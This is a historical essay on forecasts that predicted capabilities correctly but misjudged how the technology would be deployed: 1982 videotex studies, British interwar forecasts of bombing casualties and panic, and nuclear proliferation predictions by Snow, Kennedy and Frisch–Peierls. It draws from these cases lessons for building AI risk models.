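# Correct capability forecasts with wrong deployment mechanisms, and what they mean for AI risk models

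## What a technology forecast predicts: ability, route, uptake and response

A technology forecast predicts what new machines and techniques will be able to do, when, and with what effects. The debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on forecasts because the worst harms under discussion have not happened. Arguments about those harms usually start from a prediction that AI systems will have some dangerous ability by a certain year. Forecasters of earlier technologies have often predicted ability correctly but misjudged who would use the technology, by what route, how widely, and how everyone else would react.

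A technology forecast can contain four claims, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right. The first is the capability forecast, which is a prediction of what the technology will be able to do and by when. The other three describe the deployment mechanism, which is how a capability comes to have effects in the world. The pathway is the technical and institutional route by which somebody builds the capability and gets it to users. Adoption is who takes up the technology, how fast, and for what purposes. Social response is how the people, firms and governments affected behave once the technology is in use, including how they defend themselves.

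A forecaster can expect machines to gain an ability decades before it is fully deployed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, treats capability, deployment and societal transformation as separate stages. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. The wording of the questions may explain some of that 69-year gap, since framing alone can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years, but most of it must reflect something other than ability.

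### The 1982 report on teletext and videotex

An American study from 1982 illustrates all four claims. The Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, conducted it for the National Science Foundation for $226,000, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex interest remains high* (1982). Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues (1982) reported the study in a 314-page book, *Teletext and videotex in the United States*. Teletext sent pages of text one way, on an unused part of the television signal. Videotex was two-way. A household used a terminal or an adapted television set to call up pages from a central computer, usually over the telephone line. The Internet did not yet exist, and its ancestor ARPANET had fewer than 300 host computers.

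The study described American life in 1998, when a videotex or teletext service might not be in every home but was "probably in a neighbor's home". Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world* lists what people were expected to do with it, which was to send messages, look things up, shop, bank, order music on demand and read a news bulletin tailored to their interests. The New York Times story on the study, reprinted in the early electronic mailing list HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982), gives a forecast that 40 percent of households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, reports a different estimate from the same study, that close to 40 percent of households would be able to use teletext by the early 1990s. In both accounts, the pace of uptake depended on advertisers adopting the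 new medium, because their money would lower the price to subscribers.

On capability the authors did very well. Ordinary households did come to do most of these things through a screen and a network.

The videotex forecasts were wrong about the route, since the households that went online in the 1990s mostly used personal computers and the Internet. Times Mirror, the newspaper group that published the Los Angeles Times, closed its videotex service, Gateway, in 1986 with about 3,000 subscribers (Los Angeles Times, *Times Mirror to End Its Gateway Videotex Service*). Its rival Knight-Ridder had shut down Viewtron that March after spending more than $50 million, according to Poynter (2003). Pew Research Center attributes the failure mainly to slow speeds and the lack of common standards. MIT Technology Review's *Web 0.1*, which looks back at the magazine's own 1985 videotex forecast, stresses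 that videotex tied each customer to one provider's content, whereas many separate organisations ran the Internet.

The forecast of 40 percent adoption by the century's end was almost exactly right, but it was for a different system from the Internet. Newburger (2001), in the Census Bureau report *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States*, found that someone used the Internet at home in 26.2 percent of US households in December 1998 and in 41.5 percent in August 2000. Scoring only the number would count the forecast as fully correct, even though it had the wrong system.

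The predictions about social response were mixed. Tydeman and colleagues foresaw the blurring of home and work, and warned that the same systems would carry information about a household's habits out of the home. They also thought videotex might end the two-party system, as voters formed networks to support hundreds of slates of candidates. Walton reports that they expected some teachers to resist the electronic classroom and turn it into a political fight.

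At least one reader, Lauren Weinstein, saw the problems with the mechanism. Weinstein, who had three teletext magazines running at home as part of a project, replied two days after the Times story reached the mailing list. The reply argued that advertisers wanted better displays and longer advertisements than these systems could manage, that households would not tie up their only telephone line, and that most of the promising trials had given the service away and so were weak evidence of who would pay. *The Videotex Debacle* (AJR, 1994), by Gateway's former managing editor, confirms nearly all of this. The 300 households in the market test had paid nothing, which made much of the research "of dubious value". Advertisers were reluctant, and those who bought space insisted on exact copies of their logos, which loaded slowly over low-speed modems and infuriated paying customers. About 60 percent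 of subscribers left every month. Weinstein's objections were about money, telephones and habits, and required no knowledge of the future of computing.

Videotex succeeded in France, so it was not a technical dead end. The state telephone company gave terminals away from 1981, collected payment for the services through the phone bill and guaranteed that providers would be paid. Computer History Museum's *Europe and the First Mass-Market "Webs"* credits the French system, Minitel, with tens of millions of users by the 1990s, while similar systems fizzled everywhere else. The American forecasters had expected advertisers to do what the French telephone company did, so much of their error about the pathway was about who would pay for it.

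### From a capability to a harm

Some newspaper groups lost money because they guessed wrong about videotex. The same kind of mistake matters more when the forecast is about danger. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm with AI, and by which steps. A risk model adds probabilities and sizes of harm to those steps.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps from a capability to the harm it causes. Somebody develops the capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. The paper's running example is spear phishing, which is fraudulent email tailored to a particular victim. A criminal with a model that writes such emails well still has to send them, an employee has to fall for one, and the stolen documents have to reach somebody who can exploit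 them. The company can break this chain at different points by making its staff's contact details hard to find, training the staff, or keeping false documents on its servers.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023) add in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that the person doing the harm needs abilities unrelated to AI. Someone with a model that designs a new toxin still needs the ingredients and a way to make and spread it.

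Combining the two accounts gives a chain of six links: ability, access, intent or incentive, use, failure of defences, and damage. The chain also covers accidents, where the incentive is whatever led somebody to run the system. Bernardi and colleagues note that some cases of lost control over an AI system need not involve a user.

Three links are enough to show the arithmetic:

P(harm) = P(ability) × P(use, given the ability) × P(damage, given the use)

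Suppose two analysts both put the probability of the ability at 0.9 (all figures here are invented). One expects ready users and weak defences, multiplies by 0.5 and 0.6, and gets 0.27. The other expects few users and good defences, multiplies by 0.1 and 0.2, and gets 0.018. When the capability arrives on schedule, both replace 0.9 with 1, and their estimates rise to 0.30 and 0.02. The estimates still differ by a factor of 15, and the success of the capability forecast does not show which analyst is right.

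Gateway is a real example of the same calculation. By Times Mirror's own count, American homes had about 12 million personal computers. Only about 1 million of their owners had the modem needed to connect, and at most 6 percent of those lived in the company's market. That left at most 60,000 possible customers, and about one in twenty, or 3,000, subscribed. A forecaster who predicted the number of home computers exactly would still have known very little about how many people would subscribe.

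In real risk models, the links depend on each other, because when an ability becomes cheap, more people can get it and more have a reason to use it. Wide adoption matters a lot for harms that need many users but hardly at all for harms that one attacker can do alone. Most harms also have several routes, so a full model adds up a product like this for each one, and an analyst can get one route right and miss another that matters more. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for models of the pathways from capabilities to outcomes, with sensitivity analysis, a check of which assumptions change the answer most. In the calculation above, the second and third numbers change it most.

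When the ability is right and the mechanism wrong, the estimate of harm can go wrong in three ways:

- The harm is smaller than forecast, because a later link was weaker than the forecaster assumed, as with the British forecasts that air raids would break the country.
- The harm is larger than forecast, because it comes by a route that the model left out, or because more people take the technology up than the model allowed for.
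- The harm is of another kind: it may be just as large, but it reaches other people or works by other means, so the defences are in the wrong place.

### Telling a wrong mechanism from an early, vague or wrong forecast

Readers can classify almost any failed prediction as "right capability, wrong mechanism" if they define the capability loosely enough. Four questions help exclude predictions that don't belong in this category.

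1. Did the forecaster state the ability precisely enough to have been wrong about it? If not, the forecast was vague, and there is nothing to score.
2. Did the ability arrive, and roughly on time? If not, the capability forecast itself failed.
3. Did the forecaster commit to a mechanism at the time? A mechanism that later readers supply on the forecaster's behalf does not count.
4. Would waiting have fixed it? If the expected route did carry the ability in the end, some years late, the forecast was merely early.

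Evans, in *Asking the wrong questions*, describes two old forecasts, only one of which fits the pattern. In 1964 RAND polled experts on the future of automation. They expected automatic doctors and household robots by 1990 and a machine with a genius-level score on human IQ tests by 2000, yet thought that sending a newspaper to the home by fax might take until 2020. They had the order of the abilities wrong, so this case fails the second question. The forecast that fits is a 1990 report by the research firm TeleGeography, which foresaw networked home computers moving data across borders and concluded that international telephone call volumes would rise to carry the data. Evans points out that the reverse happened, and telephone calls now travel over the Internet.

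The 1982 study fits less neatly because it passes the second and third questions but has trouble with the first. Kevin Kelly, who tried to grade it in The Technium's *The Binding Uncertainty of the Present*, could award only "KINDA" because the authors rarely said how far any of the changes they predicted would go. The central term, "videotex", is also ambiguous. Library Systems Newsletter noted in 1982 that the authors also used it for any system that brought electronic information into the home, including CompuServe and The Source, two online services of the day. Two years later, a speaker quoted in Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex* (1984) excluded both for their poor graphics. The 40 percent forecast came true under the broad definition, which makes the Internet a kind of videotex, but failed almost completely under the narrow one.

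But the pathway looks wrong on either definition. Kelly's main complaint is that "two-way" in 1982 meant an exchange between a household and a large media company, which left out communication among users. This is a little harsh on the authors, who did expect people to send messages and form friendships over the network, but it seems fair as a description of how they thought the system would be organised.

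The fourth question has different answers for online shopping, which was early, and for the special terminals, which were the wrong route. Poynter's verdict on Viewtron, "right idea; wrong decade", is about right for online shopping. The consultancy Booz Allen & Hamilton had predicted electronic retailing worth $50 billion to $60 billion by the middle of the 1990s, and sales reached roughly that level only some years later. Waiting would not have rescued the terminals. Both newspaper groups gave up on them and turned to people who already owned computers, and in its last six months Viewtron grew from about 3,000 subscribers to more than 20,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986). It still made no profit, and it is hard to see how it could have with so few modems in American homes.

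## The forecast that bombing would break Britain, 1924 to 1945

Between 1924 and 1939, British officials used something very close to a risk model to forecast what an enemy air force could do to the country's cities. They estimated how many tons of bombs would fall each day, multiplied by a fixed number of casualties per ton, and predicted how the survivors would behave. Richard Titmuss reconstructed this work from government papers in an official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), mainly in the chapters *The Expected Attack* and *The Expected Consequences*. Almost every step of the forecast can be compared with what happened in the war.

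### Fifty casualties per ton

The multiplier came from sixteen night raids that German aeroplanes made on London in 1917–18, killing 270 people and injuring 818. The Air Staff, the officers at the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), believed that the raiders had dropped about 21 tons of bombs, which gives about 52 casualties per ton. In 1924 the Air Staff rounded this to fifty and proposed it for "densely populated areas such as London", assuming that a third of the casualties would be killed and the rest wounded.

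The expected tonnage rose with every revision. In the worst raid of the First World War, London had received three tons. The 1924 estimate was 100 tons on the first day, 75 on the second and 50 a day after that. In 1934 the Air Staff expected at most 150 tons a day, and in 1937 they raised the figure to 644. They estimated that Germany would have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to carry a total of 2,250 tons a day. They assumed that a third of the force would attack France, then subtracted more for British defences, bad weather and breakdowns. They also allowed for an opening blow of up to 3,500 tons in 24 hours.

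The Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war on the government's behalf, combined these parts in 1937 while costing a compensation scheme. It assumed that an attack lasting sixty days might kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. Working backwards from the total gives the sum:

600 tons a day × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1,800,000 casualties

The figure of 600 is an inference, but it is close to the Air Staff's 644, and the ratio of one dead to two injured is identical to the 1924 ratio.

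Officials based their plans on these numbers. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 local authorities received a million burial forms.

By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the multiplier had come from. The same could happen with expert multipliers in AI risk estimates. Titmuss went back to the original raids and found several problems with the figure. More than 40 percent of the casualties came from two raids, in which 17 aeroplanes dropped seven and a half tons. One disaster at a printing works in Long Acre killed 38 people and injured 85. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush for a shelter in the East End caused another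 28. The official history of the air war also put the tonnage at about 24.5, not 21. Leaving out the casualties from the shells and the rush, and using the higher tonnage, lowers the ratio to 38 casualties per ton.

A worse mistake was keeping the ratio constant. If thousands of tons were falling on London, people would leave, and others would be dead or in hospitals elsewhere, so each further ton would fall on fewer people. Officials expected millions to flee the capital but never adjusted the casualty figures to account for it.

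The Spanish Civil War provided newer evidence, but officials first used an unrepresentative part of it. In March 1938, 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, or about 72 per ton. The Air Raid Precautions Department, the Home Office branch in charge of civil defence, then used 72 instead of 50 to plan first-aid posts and rescue parties. About six months later, the Home Office received figures for almost the whole war in Barcelona, where 730 tons of bombs had killed 3.5 people and injured 13.7 per ton. The total of 17.2 casualties per ton was less than a quarter of the figure in use and very close to what British cities later experienced. Titmuss could not establish from the files whether all the departments concerned ever saw the later figures.

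### Dividing up the error

German attacks, including the flying bombs and rockets of 1944–45, killed 60,595 civilians in the United Kingdom over the whole war and seriously injured 86,182, according to HyperWar Foundation's *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*. About 150,000 more people were slightly injured. About a tenth as many people died in five and a half years as the committee had expected to die in two months.

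Two appendices to Titmuss's history, *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* and *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, show which part of the forecast's calculation was wrong. Nearly all the bombing by piloted aircraft came in 1940 and 1941.

| | 1937 forecast | Outcome, 1940 and 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | 36,000 | about 57,000 |
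| Period | 60 days | two years |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | 3.3 |
| Killed and injured | 1,800,000 | about 187,000 |

More bombs fell on the country than the committee had assumed. The tonnage is uncertain, but a correction would probably raise it, because German claims for seven heavy raids were 2.7 times the British estimates. The committee's overestimate of total casualties therefore came entirely from its figure for casualties per ton, which was about 15 times too high.

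That factor has two parts. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, the chapter that compares forecast and outcome, Titmuss concludes that a ton of high explosive dropped at night on a large British city caused 15 to 20 casualties, so the multiplier was about three times too high even for the places it was meant for. The remaining factor of five arose mostly because officials applied a London multiplier to every ton, although many bombs fell where few people lived. Incendiary bombs, which are included in the 57,000 tons but not in the city ratio, explain some of it. Even within the London region, the rate in early 1941 ranged from 2.9 casualties per ton in the emptiest areas to about 20 in the most crowded.

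The tonnage forecast was wrong about the rate of bombing, which matters a lot to whether a society will break. In March 1939 the Air Ministry expected an average of 700 tons a day for the first fortnight, or close to 10,000 tons. By Titmuss's figures, piloted aircraft dropped less than that on London in the entire war. German records give a higher number. HyperWar Foundation's *Tons of High Explosive aimed at United Kingdom Cities* lists 18,800 tons aimed at London in 71 major raids during the Blitz, between September 1940 and May 1941. Even that averages only about 75 tons a day. Lord Balfour, who chaired the Committee of Imperial Defence, had given a figure of 75 tons a day in 1922, before fifteen years of upward revisions.

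*The expected holocaust* (2008), a post on the history blog Airminded, plots the government's harsher assumptions of about 1938 against what happened. Under those assumptions, the first month would have been roughly a hundred times as bad as the worst month of the Blitz, but the total would have been only about ten times the actual total.

The capability forecast for 1939 was partly wrong. The Air Staff expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by April of that year, but Germany entered the Battle of Britain in the summer of 1940 with 840 that were fit to fly. The most the Germans ever claimed to have dropped on London in one raid was 1,184 tons, about a third of the feared opening blow. The case is a less tidy example than it first appears, because Germany did not have the predicted capability on time.

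### Predicted panic and recorded behaviour

The prediction about behaviour was based on much less evidence than the casualty figures were. In 1924 the first committee on air raid precautions concluded that the moral effect of bombing would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect. It relied partly on reports that, night after night in the winter of 1917–18, more than 100,000 Londoners had sheltered in Underground stations from perhaps half a dozen aircraft. The committee took this as a sign of weak nerves, but it seems at least as likely that people were being sensible, since planning for shelters in the city had hardly begun.

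By 1938, a group of psychiatrists from the London teaching hospitals had suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's estimates, that meant 3 to 4 million cases of acute panic, hysteria and similar conditions in the first six months. The Commissioner of Police asked for 17,000 regular troops, as well as 20,000 reserve constables, to control the exodus from London and prevent panic at the stations. But in May 1939 Professor Mira, a psychiatrist in Barcelona, told the Ministry of Health that the civil war had produced no marked increase in psychoses or neuroses there, though he did report many more injuries from reckless driving.

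The predicted mass breakdown did not happen. Titmuss's chapter on morale, *Argument of Strain*, reports that hospitals and clinics saw fewer patients with neurotic illness during the raids of 1940–41 than before. The suicide rate among women fell by about a fifth (recruitment into the forces distorts the figures for men). At the peak, in the autumn of 1940, about one Londoner in seven spent the night in a tube station or public shelter, and by November six in ten were sleeping in their own homes. Absence from work depended almost entirely on damage to houses. Workers whose homes were permanently uninhabitable took about six days off, which Titmuss thought a reasonable time to find another home and gather the family.

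People seem to have reacted more strongly to the forecast than to the bombs. Around the outbreak of war in 1939, before any raids, 1,444,000 people left Greater London. In the year from mid-1940, which included the Blitz, 914,000 left.

Some historians doubt that morale was as good as the official record suggests, a dispute Jones (2016) sets out in *Air raids and the crowd*. Angus Calder saw ample evidence in 1940 of fear "bordering on panic", and Clive Ponting attributed the "Blitz spirit" more to propaganda and censorship than to reality. As early as April 1941 Tom Harrisson, a founder of the survey organisation Mass-Observation, suggested that doctors were missing an epidemic of trauma because sufferers went to bed and stayed there. Officials also had reasons not to look for such cases. Burney (2012), in *War on fear*, points out that the law on war injuries compensated only trauma with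 a physical cause, and that researchers had to work around a belief at the Ministry of Pensions that studying neurosis would cause more of it.

In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2004) reviewed the medical literature of the time. They found little sign that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably, but did not settle how many people developed indigestion and other bodily complaints with no clear organic cause. They also noted that civilians had little to gain from going into hospital. A soldier, by contrast, might have seen it as a way to leave the front.

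The clinic figures probably do understate the distress, but Titmuss's evidence on work and shelters does not depend on them. The planners had predicted mobs at the railway stations and a collapse of public services, which would have been far more serious than unrecorded indigestion and very hard to hide.

### Germany and Japan: wrong or early?

If the forecast was merely early, it should have come true once air forces could deliver the tonnage, as they could by the later years of the war. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) gives a total of 1,360,000 tons dropped inside Germany. Spread evenly over the 66 months from December 1939 to May 1945, that is nearly 700 tons a day, the rate the Air Ministry had expected Britain to face for a fortnight. The forecasters expected this tonnage too soon, and from the German air force rather than the Allied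 ones.

They were wrong about casualties per ton. *Allied bombing and effects on German morale* (2015) quotes the survey's figures for Germany of 305,000 killed and 780,000 injured, which is fewer than one casualty per ton. *The Case of Diminishing Marginal Returns to the Strategic Bombing of Germany* puts the tonnage that the RAF dropped on cities at 523,615. Even if those bombs had caused every casualty, the ratio would be only about two per ton. Some estimates of the German dead are considerably higher, but doubling all the casualties would still leave the British multiplier more than ten times too big. The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 civilians in all of Europe, the same number that the committee expected to die in Britain within sixty days.

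The death rate in Japan came closer to the forecast. Allied aircraft dropped 160,800 tons of bombs on the home islands, less than an eighth of the German total, and a common estimate of the dead, including those from the two atomic bombs, is about 330,000. That is about two deaths per ton, compared with the 17 implied by the British multiplier. The rate was much higher than in Germany, largely because fire spread easily through crowded wooden cities.

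The belief that bombing would break a population survived the Blitz almost intact. In 1941–42 the anatomist Solly Zuckerman and the physicist J. D. Bernal surveyed the effects of the raids on Hull and Birmingham, partly through interviews with about 900 workers in Hull. According to Burney, they found no evidence of a breakdown of morale in either place. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, nevertheless used the survey to argue that bombing would break morale in Germany. Nine days before the final report appeared, he wrote in a minute to Churchill that Hull had shown signs of strain and that heavier raids on German cities would "break the spirit of the people". The closest the report came to supporting him was a closing remark that breaking a town would probably take raids about five times as heavy as any so far, a figure left blank in the earlier drafts.

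Germany fought on until Allied armies had occupied most of the country. Zuckerman's survey unit concluded in 1946 that the emphasis on civilian morale had unnecessarily prolonged the war, though Zuckerman had argued against that policy for years and was not a neutral judge. Japan surrendered without an invasion, but by then it had suffered a blockade, fire raids, two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, and historians still disagree about which of these led it to surrender. The forecast of social collapse was wrong about Britain and Germany, and Japan is weak evidence either way.

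### Poison gas

Gas is a clearer case of a correct capability forecast, because Germany had the weapon throughout the war, but it never dropped it on Britain. In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department assumed that gas would make up a quarter of the tonnage, although it called the use of gas "problematical". Jones writes that the government issued 38 million gas masks that autumn. About 75 percent of people carried one when war broke out, but only 5 percent did by the spring of 1940.

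The usual explanation for why Germany did not use gas on Britain is fear of retaliation, the reasoning that later became nuclear deterrence. British preparations may also have helped, by reducing what a gas raid could achieve. The Home Office believed that Britain was ahead of other European countries in its precautions, and Titmuss assumed that the Germans knew this. If so, the masks did some good even though nobody needed to wear them. Because no gas raid came, nobody knows how British civilians would have behaved in one. Based on later episodes in Japan and Israel, Jones suspects that gas would have worn morale down in a way that high explosive did not.

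### Whether the preparations defeated the forecast

Acting on a forecast can make it wrong, and the British government acted on this one for years. It moved children out of the cities, distributed shelters and built up rescue and hospital services. These measures must explain some of the shortfall in casualties. During the raids, children went to hospital with injuries at less than half the rate of women of working age, which Titmuss attributes to evacuation. The Ministry of Home Security studied several South London boroughs raided in December 1940 and estimated that shelters could have halved the number of people killed and seriously injured by medium-sized bombs if everyone nearby had used them, but only about half did.

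The corrected ratio for 1917–18 was 38 casualties per ton, compared with 15 to 20 in 1940–41. Shelters, evacuation and everything else that had changed between the wars could therefore explain a reduction by a factor of roughly two. That would mean far fewer casualties, but it is too small to explain the difference between 1,800,000 and 187,000.

The effect of the precautions on morale is harder to isolate. Titmuss argues that evacuation and public shelters steadied even people who never used them, because they knew they could leave if the strain became unbearable. But the government had resisted some of the measures that helped. It feared that deep shelters would turn people into "timorous troglodytes", and Londoners took over the tube stations as shelters in September 1940 before ministers allowed it. The measures that followed most directly from the forecast of panic did little, and emergency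 stations for mental casualties closed for lack of patients.

Preparing for mass death also left officials unready for the widespread homelessness that came instead. On average, a ton of high explosive on a large city killed four or five people, made 80 temporarily homeless and permanently destroyed the homes of another 35. By the end of June 1941 the raids had made about 2,250,000 people homeless for anything from a day to more than a month, counting some of them more than once. The forecasters had overestimated deaths but underestimated how much housing each ton would damage.

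Officials had the information to foresee mass homelessness. In *Preparations*, Titmuss describes a technical report of September 1936 on what a 500-pound bomb would do to a street of middle-class houses. It would wreck three or four houses on either side and do minor damage to about a hundred, while people sheltering below ground might well escape unhurt. The report was close to what happened in 1940, but it went unnoticed. The chairman of another committee raised "the neglected problem of homeless persons" in July 1937, and ministers missed the point. In July 1939 the London County Council asked to buy blankets for its rest centres, the halls and schools where bombed-out families would go, but was refused because blankets might tempt people to stay.

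*The Challenge of London's Homeless* reports that nineteen days into the Blitz, 25,000 people were living in rest centres meant for a stay of a few hours. About a third of them were there because of unexploded bombs, real or imagined. In one Stepney school, 200 to 300 people shared ten pails and coal scuttles as lavatories, and one centre in Bethnal Green had two spoons and a blunt knife.

Titmuss's explanation is that planners expected horror on such a scale that they overlooked the ordinary needs of the families who would survive it. This is persuasive, and the million burial forms support it, but the same chapters give an equally good explanation, a dispute over who should pay, which a more accurate casualty forecast would not have settled. The Treasury treated the homeless as a matter for the poor law, the old system of local relief for the destitute, and would pay only for those who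 crossed from one authority's area into another's. Local authorities were therefore supposed to divide the cost of crockery and blackout material between "natives" and "refugees", and many did very little.

The planners' own tonnage forecast should have alarmed them about housing. If 700 tons of bombs a day had fallen on built-up areas and done as much damage per ton as they did in London, they would have forced about 80,000 people a day out of their homes. The real attack was slow enough for the authorities to catch up. Raids slackened between December 1940 and February 1941, and by mid-1941 the London region had 780 rest centres with room for about 105,000 people.

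## Nuclear and biological weapons: forecasts of use and spread

In May 1939 C. P. Snow, a British physicist turned novelist, wrote an editorial in *Discovery*, the science magazine he edited, arguing against the fear of air raids. The preface to his book *The Physicists* (1980) credits him with being right, because Britain survived the attacks he had played down. In 1960 Snow forecast far more destruction from nuclear weapons than occurred.

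In 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs that were known to work. The open questions were who else would build them and whether anyone would use them.

### Snow's certainty and Kennedy's fear

Snow made the forecast in "The Moral Un-neutrality of Science", a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He said the nuclear powers could accept limits on their weapons, beginning with a ban on tests, and run some risk that the other side would cheat. Otherwise the arms race would go on and other countries would join it. Snow said it was certain that China and several other states would then have bombs within six years, and that some of the bombs would go off within ten.

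Later writers changed Snow's forecast as they repeated it. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) quoted Snow as saying that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their arsenals. Levine, a colleague who heard the lecture, gives the condition as complete and immediate disarmament. In *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, the political scientist John Mueller (2018) leaves out the condition and says Snow was certain that several weapons would go off.

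The forecast's score depends on how its condition is worded. On Schelling's version the forecast failed, since the two superpowers' combined arsenals grew during the 1960s and no war came. On the wording of the speech, a defender of Snow could point out that a partial test ban was agreed in 1963. This defence is weak, because the treaty allowed underground tests and the arms race continued, which Snow had said would end in disaster. He was right about China, which tested a bomb in 1964, but wrong about the several other states and the explosions.

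President Kennedy worried about the same spread of weapons. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked whether he still had hope of a test ban. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful" (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). A moment later he raised the top of the range for the 1970s to 25.

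Five states had tested a nuclear bomb by 1970, and Israel probably had a few untested ones. India's test in 1974 brought the total to seven at most. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *World appears on track for even more dangerous Cold War 2.0* (2024), the journalist David Hoffman still counted only nine nuclear states. These were the United States, Russia, China and six others, which University of Colorado Boulder lists as Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

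Kennedy's words "unless we are successful" make his forecast hard to score. He was arguing for a treaty, and in a speech that June, reprinted by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), he said that a test ban would check "the further spread of nuclear arms". If treaties did hold the numbers down, his warning helped to prevent what it predicted. But he had also made the forecast without the condition. Mueller quotes him as predicting, during the 1960 election campaign, that "ten, 15, or 20" countries might have a nuclear capability by the next election. Five countries had the bomb on election day in 1964.

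Kennedy's forecast may have been partly right, because it referred to nuclear "capability". According to Mueller, dozens of technologically sophisticated countries have considered a nuclear arsenal, and very few have built one. Kennedy was probably closer to the truth about how many countries could build a bomb than about how many would want to.

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, made a much better forecast with far less information. In March 1940 they wrote a memorandum for the British government explaining that a bomb made from uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, was feasible. Its non-technical part, reprinted in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), described what such a weapon would do to people and how a country could respond.

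Frisch and Peierls reasoned from the physics that the blast would probably destroy the centre of a big city and that no structure could resist it. The wind would carry radioactive material for miles, so the bomb "could probably not be used without killing large numbers of civilians". No shelter would be effective on a large scale. If Germany had the bomb, the best reply would therefore be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb", and Britain should start work on one even if it never meant to attack anyone. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* reads this as anticipating mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed.

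Some of Frisch and Peierls's technical estimates were badly wrong. They put the critical size, the smallest amount of uranium that will explode, at about a pound, but the true figure for a bare sphere is more than a hundred pounds. They thought separating the uranium might take several months at best, in a plant small enough to escape notice, whereas the American plants were enormous and took years. But they warned that the critical size was the one real uncertainty, and that a larger figure would make the bomb harder to build.

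Their reasoning about the mechanism didn't depend on these errors, so it was still correct. A bomb that needs a hundred times more uranium still destroys a city centre, and its fallout still drifts. They also left open what they had no way of knowing. They thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon and quite possible that nobody there had thought of it, and they disclaimed any competence to judge its strategic value. The British planners of the 1930s, by contrast, had applied a casualty ratio from sixteen small raids to attacks hundreds of times heavier.

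Frisch and Peierls were least accurate in predicting what their own side would do. They suggested that the civilian deaths might make the bomb "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". The Generalist Academy's *The atom bomb memo* (2022) counts this as their mistake, since the Allies went on to use the bomb on two cities. By 1945 the British and Americans had been burning cities with conventional bombs for years, and the reluctance to kill civilians that seemed natural in March 1940 had largely gone.

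### Why nobody has used one since 1945

The U.S. Intellectual History Blog lists several rival explanations for the absence of nuclear war: luck, intermittently skilful diplomacy, informal rules between the superpowers, deterrence, and the memory of the Second World War. Historians probably do not agree on the answer, according to the blog.

The main evidence for deterrence is that no nuclear state has fought an all-out war with another. Mueller objects that there was nothing to deter. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied the records of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, and found that all its war plans assumed an attack by NATO. The objection is serious but not decisive, because Soviet officers wrote those plans when nuclear weapons already existed. Mueller also points out that Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 and that Argentina seized the Falklands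 from Britain in 1982. These cases show that having the bomb does not prevent every attack, though deterrence could still prevent the largest ones.

Deterrence is a poor explanation for why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in the Korean War. It had hundreds of them, North Korea had none and the Soviet Union had few, yet American leaders chose not to use them, as Levine notes. Schelling gave much of the credit to a taboo, a shared feeling that nuclear weapons are different from all others and that nobody may use them first. Mueller's alternative explanation is that ordinary bombs could destroy nearly any target just as well. Both accounts predict restraint, so restraint alone doesn't show which is right. Schelling had better evidence in the fact that John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, complained about the taboo in 1953 and wanted to get rid of it, which he would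 have had little reason to do if it didn't exist.

Treaties and practical difficulty mostly explain why so few states have the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. But the countries most willing to sign were those that did not want the bomb, so their restraint is partly a cause of the treaty's success as well as a result of it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. Mueller thinks that states mostly held back because the weapons are difficult and expensive to acquire and provoke neighbours. *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)*, a commentary on Mueller's book, guesses that he underrates controls on the spread of weapons, "but not by a ton".

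These explanations concern different steps between having a capability and causing damage, so several can be true together, but they differ on what would bring the danger back. Cheaper technology will raise the numbers if difficulty has kept them low. If the taboo has prevented use, a single use could weaken it everywhere. Wilson complains in *The dataset* that deterrence theory rests on very few facts, and the same is true of the other explanations.

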